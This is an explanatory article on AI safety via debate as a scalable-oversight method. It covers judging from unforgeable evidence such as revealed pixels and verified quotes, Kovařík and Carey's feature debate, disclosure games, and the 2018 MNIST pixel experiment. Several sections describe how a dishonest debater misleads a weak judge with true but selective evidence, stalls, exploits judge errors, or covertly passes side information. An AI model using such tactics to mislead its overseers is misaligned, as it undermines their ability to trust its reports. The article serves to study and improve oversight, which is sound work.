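# AI debates judged on revealed evidence: single pixels and verified quotes

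## How a debate can rest on evidence that cannot be faked

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know or understand more than the people checking them. Two agents argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from a weakness in ordinary training, which rewards outputs that look good to people and so works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI beyond that point scalable oversight.

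In the simplest form of the game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and declares a winner. The contest is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to leave the other's misleading statements unchallenged.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. Precommitment, the strict version of this rule, requires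 a debater to name its answer before revealing any evidence and forbids changing it later.

The judge in this example follows one line of argument and never gets a full list of the considerations for and against each place. She can trust where the argument ends only if the opponents were good enough to steer it to the point that matters. The method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent that trains to win should gradually become more honest, since its lies keep losing to opponents who expose them; otherwise, the same training produces only a skilled persuader. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

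### Why the judge has to see something real

Some disputes end at a point the judge can settle alone. A novice cannot evaluate a strong move in the board game Go, but she can watch two experts play the game out and then count the score. Other questions concern material too large to show a judge in full. Irving and colleagues give the examples of deciding whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports cosmic inflation (the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast) and finding the best article about cats on the whole internet. For such cases, they let the debaters reveal small parts of the material in their statements, such as one region of the photograph or part of a web page.

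Revealed evidence can settle a debate only if it cannot be faked. For example, suppose both debaters have seen how a coin landed, but the judge never will. One says heads and the other says tails. The honest debater can describe the coin in detail, but the opponent can give the same speech with the two words swapped. The judge stays at 50% however long they talk. Refuting a lie is supposed to be easier than telling one, but here a refutation gives the judge no information, whereas seeing the coin would settle the debate.

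The same thing can happen with text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates between large language models (LLMs) about stories that the judge could not read. They note that without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

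A very small amount of unforgeable evidence can still help a judge a great deal. OpenAI's plain-language account, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can lie in anything they say, but each can reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be truthful. If Alice falsely claims that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right, so her claim becomes more credible even though nobody has revealed anything. This reasoning works only if the judge understands what Bob's silence means and the dispute really does depend on the colour of one spot. OpenAI reported that the honest side tends to win, but had only played the game informally at that point.

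### Authentic, relevant, representative

Revealed evidence is a piece of the hidden image or text that a debater shows the judge and cannot falsify. In the pixel games, the debater chooses a location and the software copies the value there. In the text games, a program searches the source for the debater's quotation, and only a word-for-word match counts as a verified quote. Both mechanisms are simple and very hard to cheat, but people can easily overestimate what they establish.

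Suppose a debate is about whether the engineer in a hidden science-fiction story wrecked the ship. A debater quotes the line "Maro still had the wrench in his hand when the lights went out." The program finds the sentence in the story, so the quote is authentic. It is also relevant because it bears on the question. A verified sentence about the green sky over the landing field would be authentic but irrelevant. Now suppose that three pages later the crew finds a meteor hole in the generator. The quote is still authentic and relevant, but it isn't representative. Evidence is representative when reading the rest of the source would not make someone revise what the evidence had led them to believe.

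Displaying a pixel or matching a quote to the source text guarantees that the evidence is authentic, but not that it is relevant. How much this matters depends on the material. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that randomly chosen patches of a simple picture mostly favour the right label, while random lines from a book will very rarely help with a specific question about it. A debater with an interest in the outcome therefore has to find the relevant lines.

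Even when every piece of evidence is authentic, a debater can still use selective evidence, choosing pieces because they mislead or so that others stay hidden. No string matcher could catch this, because checking whether the pieces are representative would require working out what the whole source implies, and that would be enough to answer the question without a debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, make a related point in a formal model. Even when the verdict is correct and every report is accurate, a debater still decides which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Their theorem concerns a debater who uses this same freedom to pass on information about a side matter while still winning, so it does not show that selection produces wrong verdicts.

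The judge has to decide whether a quote is relevant, and the opponent has to counter an unrepresentative quote with better ones. For example, the honest debater has read the page about the meteor and can quote it. Most of the experiments test whether opponents do this reliably and within the space they have.

### Pixels alone, or quotes inside speeches

Experimenters have built two different games around evidence that cannot be faked. In one, each debater declares a label for an image and then communicates only by revealing pixels, as in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. A dishonest debater can mislead only through the false label and the choice of pixels. The honest debater is equally restricted and can answer a misleading pixel only by revealing another.

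In the other game, debaters argue freely and use verified quotes as evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave each human debater up to 750 characters a turn, of which at most 250 could be quotes from the story. The interface highlighted those quotes in yellow so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The rest of the speech could contain anything, including falsehoods about what the quotes meant or what happened between them. Khan and colleagues used a similar setup for language models, with a tool that labels each quote verified or unverified. A liar can do far more with words than with pixels, but the honest side can also use words to explain the trick, for example by telling the judge that the engineer was carrying the wrench because he had been fixing a pump.

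The LessWrong post offers an intuition about what arguments add to the evidence. A judge with unlimited computing power who saw only part of the evidence would not need arguments, since it could work out for itself everything the debaters might say about that part. Arguments help a judge whose thinking is limited, because the debaters do some of the thinking. On this view, a debate with quotes gives the judge both evidence she lacked and reasoning she had not done, and a good result does not by itself show which of them mattered.

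### Why experimenters hide the source

Some debate experiments study the supervision of superhuman systems by hiding a short story from a judge who could easily understand it. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters who were more capable than the judge, but in 2018 machines were worse than people at most tasks. They therefore gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge rather than reasoning, by letting them see a source that the judge does not. In OpenAI's description, the full image represents information beyond human scale, and each pixel represents one point in a discussion.

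Hiding the source also makes it easier to measure what the judge learns from a debate, because the experimenter knows the right answer and the judge starts out ignorant. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories partly because judges can't use general knowledge to guess what happens in them. In 91% of their debates, the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. A judge who starts near 50% and mostly ends up right has learned something from the debate.

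But missing information is easier to fix than missing ability, because a judge can be shown a page she lacks but gains little from seeing a proof she cannot follow. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the judge in the quote experiments "artificially" limited, and argue that the gap between people and superhuman systems will extend to reasoning, creativity and much else. Michael and colleagues list the same concern among the limits of their study. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from fetching evidence rather than from checking claims better. More recent work often creates the gap another way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct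 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, hide no text and choose debaters that are more capable than the judges.

### Budgets, the lone consultant, and what counts as success

An evidence budget limits how much of the hidden source the debaters can reveal, so that the judge never sees all of it. Michael and colleagues note that in an endless debate, the debaters could end up quoting the entire story, and the judge would then know as much as they do. With 250 characters of quotation for each of two debaters and stories averaging 27,700 characters, one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story. The LessWrong post cuts each image into 36 cells and reveals four of them.

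A tight budget helps keep the test fair, but it also gives more power to whoever selects the evidence. A single agent that chooses all four cells out of 36 can look through 58,905 combinations for the most misleading one. The budget also limits how much the honest debater can reveal to correct a misleading selection.

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. In the text experiments, the experimenters assign the consultant's answer, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's character and quote limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much material as a round of debate.

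They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings steer a model. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured like a consultancy. But a real assistant does not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues think the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, and Elasky and colleagues avoid it by letting the consultant defend its own answer. In the image version in the LessWrong post, the consultant also chooses, picking whichever label it can get the judge to score highest. So "debate beat consultancy" can mean different things in different papers, depending on who chose the consultant's answer.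 Comparing debate with a judge who answers unaided is a separate test.

Two measures of success are judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's final answer is true, and honest win rate, which is how often the debater assigned the true answer wins. The two are equal when the judge must choose between one true answer and one false one, but they can differ when there are more options. For example, a judge who sees a few pixels of a 5 may think 3 is the most likely digit but still rank 5 above the liar's 6. The honest debater then wins even though the judge's best guess is wrong.

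Selection accuracy is how often the first agent chooses a true claim to defend, so it applies only where that agent has a choice. If the agent sees 100 whole pictures and names the right digit for 90 of them, selection accuracy is 90%. If the judge sees four cells of each picture, does not hear the agent's claim, and gets 60 right, judge accuracy is 60%. Judge accuracy can also be higher than selection accuracy, if the agent often defends false claims and the judge catches most of them.

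The LessWrong post contains a real case close to the first one. In one version of its digit game, selection accuracy was 93.80% and judge accuracy was 58.41%. The rules allowed the second agent to name the same digit as the first, and it often did. Neither agent could then gain anything from its choice of cells, so the judge saw what were effectively random patches. The post treats selection accuracy as the main measure because people would use the agent's answer once training is over. Irving and colleagues had likewise described deployment as the agents stating their answers, with no need to run the debate.

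## What theory says about judging from a few true facts

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes there are below a huge number x, in which a weak judge can be certain of the right answer. Testing one number for primality is quick, but there are too many to test them all, and even the best known shortcut takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits in x. One debater, Alice, states a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half, which commits her to a total for the upper half as well. If her total for the whole range is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests.

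A small example shows why lying fails. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She says that four are below 8, which is true, and three are from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and does the same after each further split. Alice claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, then one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, then none at 14 and one at 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Wherever she put the extra prime, Bob could have followed it to a false claim about a single number. If she had told the truth from the start, she would have described the final number correctly whichever halves Bob picked. For numbers of up to 64 bits, the debate takes 64 halvings and one primality test.

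Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, enough turns and a suitable judge who can do only quick calculations, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one agent's answer with no opponent present can solve only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. They offer this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

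The judge in the prime game checks only one number out of a vast range, which is enough because Alice's claims form an unbroken chain from the grand total down to that number. The judge can also be sure of a revealed pixel, but it usually doesn't settle the debate, because a debater who says that the hidden digit is a 6 has made no claim about, for example, the ninth pixel in the fourteenth row. If that pixel is white, a 6 becomes slightly more or less likely relative to a 5, but both remain possible. The line about Maro and the wrench also shifts the odds without settling the question. The verdict therefore depends on how many facts the budget allows, who picks them, and what the judge makes of the facts she doesn't see.

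### Eleven hidden bits

Suppose eleven bits are hidden from the judge, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is which value is more common. Both debaters see all eleven. They take turns revealing a bit or passing, and each reveals only bits that favour its own side. If there are six 1s and five 0s, and each side reveals five bits, the judge sees a tie with one bit still hidden. The honest debater can then settle the question by revealing the sixth 1, while the dishonest debater has no 0s left to reveal.

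Splits of 6 to 5 make up 924 of the 2,048 possible strings, or 45%. If the judge sides with whoever showed more bits and guesses when they tie, her accuracy is 53% with three reveals a side, 61% with four, 77% with five and 100% with six. Ten bits drawn at random would give her 88% accuracy, better than five reveals a side. With five reveals each, two debaters who are trying to win always tie on a 6–5 split, but a random draw leaves out a minority bit in nearly half of those cases, so the true majority shows.

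A different question about the same eleven bits can require four reveals. The first three bits give the address of one of the other eight, and the answer is the value of the bit at that address. Revealing the three address bits and the bit they point to proves the answer, even if the opponent reveals all the other bits. With only three reveals, the honest debater has to leave out part of the proof. If she leaves out an address bit, she hasn't ruled out a second location, and in some layouts that location holds the opposite value, which her opponent can then reveal.

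The gap between the two questions grows with the size of the material. For a million bits, proving a majority takes more than half a million reveals, while following an address takes about 21. Questions about a story can be of either kind. "What did the crew find behind the generator?" is probably like following an address, because one passage answers it outright. "Was the engineer a careful man?" is closer to a majority vote over everything he does. An amount of evidence that is more than enough for the first question can be far too little for the second, and the judge, who hasn't read the story, may not know which kind she is facing.

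### A judge who takes every fact at face value

Inspired by the 2018 digit experiment, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned this sort of game into a general model called feature debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. A world w is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. In the digit game, the features would be pixels. The debaters argue over the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1, so the question can be yes-or-no or about how likely something is. Both debaters see the whole world and give their answers at the same time. Then, in random order, they take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features.

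The judge ends with an estimate of f, and each debater is rewarded for having its own answer close to that estimate and its opponent's answer far from it. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play makes this error zero in every possible world. They leave out lies about the features, because an opponent could point out such a lie and the judge could check and punish it.

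Their judge is very capable in one respect and naive in another. She knows how common every kind of world is and updates on what she sees without making mistakes, so her estimate is

$$\hat f = \mathbf{E}[\,f \mid \text{the features revealed}\,].$$

The judge treats the revealed features as though they had turned up by chance, and never asks why a debater revealed one rather than another.

With such a judge, the debaters have no reason to aim at the truth as such. One will push her estimate up, the other will push it down, and both can work out in advance where she will end up. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval between two estimates: the one she reaches when the first speaker pushes up and the second pushes down, and the one she reaches when they swap directions. Debaters benefit from honesty only to the extent that this interval is close to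 the truth.

The error is zero if f depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone, whatever the opponent does. With N + 1 features, the guarantee can fail completely. For some functions, the error is 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for others it averages 1/2 over all worlds. These results are for the hardest questions and can be too pessimistic for easier ones. Both of the eleven-bit questions depend on all eleven bits, so the guarantee applies to them only when N is at least 11, although six reveals are enough for one and four for the other.

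Kovařík and Carey build three kinds of question on which feature debate does badly, and in each of them every revealed fact is true.

In the first, the two sides need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the answer is yes only if eight independent conditions all hold, each with a prior chance of one half, and all eight do hold. The honest debater has to reveal all eight, while her opponent only has to reveal facts that have no bearing on the question. If she can reveal only four, the judge puts the chance of yes at just 1/16. To get the maximal error, their proof uses features that can take any value between 0 and 1 and conditions that hold only at exactly 1. A judge who has seen all but one of these conditions satisfied still puts the chance of yes at zero.

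The second kind is unstable. If the question is whether the number of 1s in a list is odd or even, the last hidden bit can always change the answer. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the judge stays at 50% until she has seen every bit, and both debaters do best to answer "one half". If 1s are rare but the list contains many, she is almost sure after every reveal that no 1s remain, so each new 1 swings her from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.

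The third lets a dishonest debater stall. Kovařík and Carey modify a question by adding an unlikely problem that would make the answer no and an equally unlikely fix that would cancel the problem. These additions don't change the judge's initial estimate that the answer is yes. When the dishonest debater truthfully reveals the problem, her estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. The question can contain many such pairs, so that the dishonest debater can keep revealing problems until the debate runs out of turns. It can instead contain a single problem that takes k turns to explain away.

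In the model, if the interval of optimal answers has width δ, going second is worth up to δ to a debater, and the debate's error is at least δ/2. An experimenter can therefore run the same debate in both orders and be suspicious if the result changes. Getting the same result both times does little to show that the answer is right. In the proof for the question with many conditions, the judge ends at zero in either order and the interval has zero width, but the answer is as wrong as it can be.

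Debate works better on questions where the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a single claim. In log-odds, the judge's final belief is her starting point plus the strength of each piece in favour, minus the strength of each piece against. Each debater shows its strongest pieces, and the order no longer matters. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the honest debater has ten pieces that each double the odds in its favour, and the liar has four that each double the odds the other way. All fourteen pieces together would give odds of 64 to 1 for the honest debater. After three rounds, the judge has seen three pieces from each side and is back at even odds. After six, she has seen six pieces from the honest debater and all four of the liar's, so the odds are 4 to 1.

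The judge's error comes from the difference in strength between the evidence each side has not yet shown. It is small if a few strong pieces account for most of the evidence's total strength. If the debaters show their strongest pieces first, no hidden piece can be stronger than the weakest one its side has already shown, so a judge who knows how many relevant features there are can put an upper limit on the error.

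Kovařík and Carey also bound the error when the designer knows beforehand that each feature can move the answer at most half as much as the one before. The debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down and L measures how sharply the answer can change between similar worlds. With L = 1, the bound is 1/16 after 16 rounds and about 1/1,000 after 100. A photograph whose large shapes determine its label might come close to meeting the condition that features matter less and less, but a mystery story in which one late sentence reverses the answer would not.

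Kovařík and Carey think debate's success depends critically on debaters making high-level claims and being held to them, but their model doesn't allow this. In a cat-or-dog dispute like OpenAI's, for example, one debater might say that a brown patch is a dog's ear and the other that it is a white cat's collar, narrowing their dispute until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. As in the prime game, the claims link the answer to the thing the judge checks.

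### Reading what a debater leaves out

A judge who takes facts at face value also ignores the information in what debaters don't show. In the earlier majority question with five reveals a side, suppose there are eight 1s and three 0s. One debater shows five 1s, and the other shows three 0s and stops. A face-value judge treats the three hidden bits as coin tosses and gives the 1s a 7/8 chance of being the majority. But the second debater would have shown a fourth 0 if there were one, so a judge who considers why he stopped knows that all three hidden bits are 1s.

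Economists study this kind of inference in disclosure games, also called persuasion games, where an informed party can hide evidence but can't falsify it. The literature began with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He earns more when the customer buys more.

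Suppose every used car comes with an inspection score from 1 to 5, and the seller decides whether to show it. A seller with a 5 shows it. Buyers can then infer that a hidden score is 4 at best, so a seller with a 4 does better to show it than to let buyers think his car might be worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and a 2, until buyers treat silence as a 1 and nobody gains by hiding a score. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and the interested party responds with full disclosure.

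If this carried over to debates with revealed evidence, selective evidence would be harmless, because judges would assume the worst about whatever a debater left out. But Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the decision-maker can detect when something is missing. An evidence budget deliberately breaks the first condition. Every debater has to leave out nearly all of the story, so an omission doesn't show that a debater is hiding something. The second condition also fails, because a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know whether it contains a passage that would hurt the debater's case. The quote experiments look much more like another version of the game in Milgrom's paper, in which the interested party reports what suits him best and withholds the rest.

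A judge who sees only a few facts can still learn from an omission if she knows what the debater could have shown instead. Suppose a speaker has several equally informative signals and may show only one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, describe a solution from an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty in which the signals have a fixed order, and a judge who is shown the fourth takes this to mean that the first three were unfavourable. Showing the fourth signal therefore helps the speaker less than showing the first would have, even though both carry the same amount of information.

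### Two facts out of five

Glazer and Rubinstein apply this idea to debates. In their model, five independent facts bear on a decision. Each fact favours one of two debaters, and the right decision is the one that most of the facts support. The listener knows none of the facts. The debaters know all five, but they can't lie, and each can only raise facts in its own favour. The listener hears just two facts in total, so she can never see a majority directly. She decides by a rule, fixed beforehand, for which pairs of facts should persuade her. The five facts can fall in 32 possible ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead a rule to the wrong result.

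Suppose a single speaker may present two of five facts to a listener. If any two facts on his side persuade her, she makes 10 mistakes, one for each case in which he has exactly two. A better rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both presented facts to come from the same group. A speaker with a majority of the facts can always meet this requirement, because at least two of his three or more facts must be in the same group. A speaker with only two facts can meet it in four cases, so the listener makes four mistakes, the minimum for a single speaker.

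When both debaters speak at once with one fact each, even the best rule makes five mistakes, slightly more than with no opponent. Letting one speak first and the other reply lowers the minimum to three. In Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, the listener sides with the second debater only if he answers fact 1 with fact 2, fact 2 with 3 or 5, fact 3 with 4, fact 4 with 2 or 5, or fact 5 with 1 or 4. Under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 rebuts the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has such a pair, although all five facts are equally informative. The listener can learn about the unmentioned facts from the second debater's choice of reply.

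| What the listener does | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One speaker, any two facts persuade | 10 |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 |
| Both speak at once, best rule | 5 |
| One speaks and the other replies, best rule | 3 |
| One speaks and the other replies, simple grouping rule | 7 |
| One speaks and the other replies, listener only counts facts | 15 on average |

The grouping rule in the table is simple enough for people to put into words. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a debate about education in five capital cities, in which a speaker must answer a claim about a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. With a rule this simple, the listener would do better without the opponent, because he makes seven mistakes in the debate but only four when a single speaker must draw both facts from one of the same two groups.

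The last row follows from the set-up. A listener who only counts facts hears one from each side in 30 of the 32 cases. If she tosses a coin each time, she makes 15 mistakes on average. So almost all of the benefit of the sequential debate comes from how she interprets the reply.

That interpretation rests on assumptions that don't hold for a naive judge. The judge has to know how many facts there are and that they count equally. Both debaters have to know all the facts and play their best against her rule, so that a weak reply means the debater had no better one. She also has to stick to her rule even when it overrides the plain meaning of what she hears. The classifier that judged the 2018 digit game learned from randomly chosen pixels, so it couldn't infer anything from what a debater left out. A person reading quotes from a story may want to make such inferences, but she doesn't know how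 many relevant passages exist. Clever play by everyone also doesn't guarantee a good result. In another equilibrium of the same game, which Glazer and Rubinstein find particularly natural, the debaters raise their facts in numerical order and the listener reasons correctly about what they skipped, but still makes seven mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that people read replies this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University which city would best answer a claim about falling education levels in Bangkok. Half of 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the claim was about Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Of 58 students who had to answer an expert's report about Tuesday's television, about 69% preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's. A distant reply may look like an admission that the nearby one was unfavourable.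 The groups were small and the students were picking arguments rather than judging them, so these results are only weak evidence of how judges would behave.

All of these mistakes disappear if the debaters can do more than display favourable facts. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a variant in which the first debater must list three facts that he says are on his side, and the second wins only by showing that one of them isn't. The listener sees at most one fact and never decides wrongly. The same method works on the eleven bits. A debater who says that 1s are in the majority names six locations, and the opponent reveals one that holds a 0, if there is one. A single reveal is enough, whereas the pure revealing game needed six from one side. Both methods work like the prime game, because the list is a claim that one revealed fact can disprove.

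### Accepting a claim only on checks that it could have failed

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), a single language model defends a claim, as in consultancy, to a person who can check only small parts of it. The person gives no credit for a persuasive explanation and decides whether to accept the claim based only on the checks it passes.

As a running example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists all J requirements, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, she picks one at random and uses the original records to check whether the schedule meets it. If the schedule has a conflict, she finds one with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J.

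The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

She keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. She accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take, and rejects if she runs out of rounds first. The paper proves that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. This is because the expected score for a false claim never rises between rounds. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

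The theorem assumes that its most important conditions hold. Someone has to establish, before each round, a limit on how often a false claim would pass that check, and also a minimum for how reliably the person performs it, including when the model's reply is designed to confuse her. Clarifying questions don't add to the score. The person may choose some checks herself based on her suspicions, as long as a fixed share of the rounds uses a check with a known chance of catching a false claim.

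Even then, the protection can take many rounds. With ten requirements and no human error, getting the risk of a false acceptance down to 5% takes 29 random draws, and with a hundred requirements it takes 299. The organiser would do better to check each requirement once, which takes only ten or a hundred checks. Longer reviews also endanger true claims, because one inadequate reply or one mistake by the reviewer can get them rejected. If the model replies adequately 99% of the time and the reviewer judges correctly 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 56% chance of getting through 29 rounds.

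The method works better when each check is likely to expose a falsehood. One such check uses a small random calculation to test a claimed matrix product, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks accept a wrong product less than 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact test, but a person who gets it wrong 6.2% of the time can't meet a 5% error target. The random check's advantage depends on the paper's assumed figures for how hard each task is. If full multiplication is somewhat easier than assumed, it also meets the target.

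By this standard, a verified quote alone is no evidence that a debater's answer is true. The string matcher passes every authentic quote, whether the debater is defending a true answer or a false one, so q is 1 and the score doesn't change. Ten more quotes would not help, because a liar who quotes accurately passes those checks too. A check would raise the score only if a false answer were likely to fail it, and checking a random page of the story would seldom achieve this because such a page rarely bears on the question.

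Instead of drawing a fact to check at random, the judge can let an informed opponent choose it. If a debater lists six bits and only one is false, a random draw finds it one time in six, while an opponent who has seen the bits finds it every time. In the prime game, if Alice hides a single false prime among the numbers of up to 64 bits, a judge who chose each half by tossing a coin would reach it about once in 18 quintillion attempts, while Bob can reach it in 64 turns. But the judge loses the random draw's guarantee against every possible strategy, because Bob has to know where the lie is and want to expose it.

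## The 2018 digit experiment: pixels shown to a fixed classifier

An informed opponent can find evidence that a random draw would miss, but the liar in a debate also chooses evidence. Irving and colleagues measured the net effect in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each 28-by-28-pixel image shows one white digit on a black background. Nobody can speak, and the debaters see the whole image while the judge sees four or six of its pixels.

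### The game and its judge

The experimenters assign one player to be honest and the other to lie. In the full proposal, agents choose their own answers, but fixed roles let the experimenters test directly whether honesty is the winning strategy. If the honest player beats every possible liar, an agent trained to play as well as possible should end up honest.

Suppose the hidden digit is a 5. Bob says it is a 5 and Alice says it is a 6. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has four or six. They may reveal only nonzero pixels (those that aren't completely black). In the example Irving and colleagues give in OpenAI's summary, Alice picks pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 5 and a 6 share. Bob responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most MNIST images of a 6 are black. The judge scores all ten digits, but only the scores for 5 and 6 count, and Bob wins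 if 5 scores higher.

The judge is a small convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. Its design comes from a beginners' tutorial, with only the input changed. The input is two grids the size of the image. The first has a 1 at each revealed location and a 0 everywhere else. The second has the brightness of each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The first grid adds no information to the second, because nobody may reveal a black pixel in this game. If they could, the first grid would distinguish revealed black pixels from unrevealed pixels.

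Before any debate took place, Irving and colleagues trained one judge to identify digits from six pixels and another to do so from four. Each judge trained on randomly chosen nonzero pixels, the six-pixel judge for 30,000 batches of 128 examples and the four-pixel judge for 50,000 batches. Given random pixels from new images, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

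The judges were not trained any further after that. Training them on the pixels that debaters choose would have required supplying the right answer to each debate. Irving and colleagues considered this a particularly bad way to test the method, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### How the computer played both sides

Nobody trained the debaters either. For each move, a program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of the game and focuses on the promising ones. Each trial, or rollout, picks pixels for both players until the debate is over, and the judge then scores the result. The program records that score for each pixel picked and uses these records to guide the next trial. After 10,000 rollouts, the player reveals the pixel that the search tried most often.

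A rule called PUCT decides which pixel to try next. Irving and colleagues print it, in slightly different notation, as choosing the pixel with the largest value of

$$U(s,a) = \frac{c\,P\,\sqrt{T(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here s is the current position, meaning the pixels revealed so far, and a is the pixel under consideration. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that pixel from that position, and T(s) is the total for all available pixels. P is the weight a pixel gets before the search tries it. A trained network would normally supply this weight, but here it is the same for every pixel, one divided by the number of nonzero pixels. The constant c, set to 1, controls how strongly the search favours pixels it has tried less often.

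For example, suppose an image has 100 nonzero pixels and the search has made 400 tries from the opening position. An untried pixel has a U of 0.01 × 20 / 1 = 0.2, while a pixel tried 19 times has a U of 0.01.

This formula must be only part of the rule. U is always largest for the least-tried pixel, so a search using it alone would try all pixels about equally often, and the most-tried pixel would be little better than a random choice. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the full rule in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is to pick the move with the largest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where Q is the move's estimated value. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) explains the sum as a balance between moves that seem good and moves the search has visited less often. Irving and colleagues presumably used Q as well and left it out of the printed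 formula.

Even with a good rule, 10,000 rollouts cover only a small part of the game, because an image with 100 nonzero pixels has about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. The search is sparse at the start, but by the last move only 95 pixels remain, and it can try each about 100 times.

The liar also has to choose which false digit to claim. The program plays a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar wins the image if any of them succeeds, so small errors in the search favor the liar. If the honest player could always win but lost 1% of games because of search errors, he would lose at least one of the nine on about 9% of images. To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie, which makes 27 games per image for each order of play. The averaging raised the honest win rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels,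 and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

The two players run the same software with opposite goals. The honest player looks for the pixels that most favour the true label, rather than those that give a fair picture of the digit, and the liar does the same for the false label. Both can test their moves on the judge before making them, which no one could do with a human judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of debaters that make no generalisation errors, which are the mistakes a trained system makes on examples it hasn't seen. The judge does make such errors, and the liar can search for them.

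### What a liar gains by not naming the lie

Irving and colleagues also ran the game without precommitment. In that version, the liar doesn't declare a digit, the judge picks whichever of the ten digits scores highest, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
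| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
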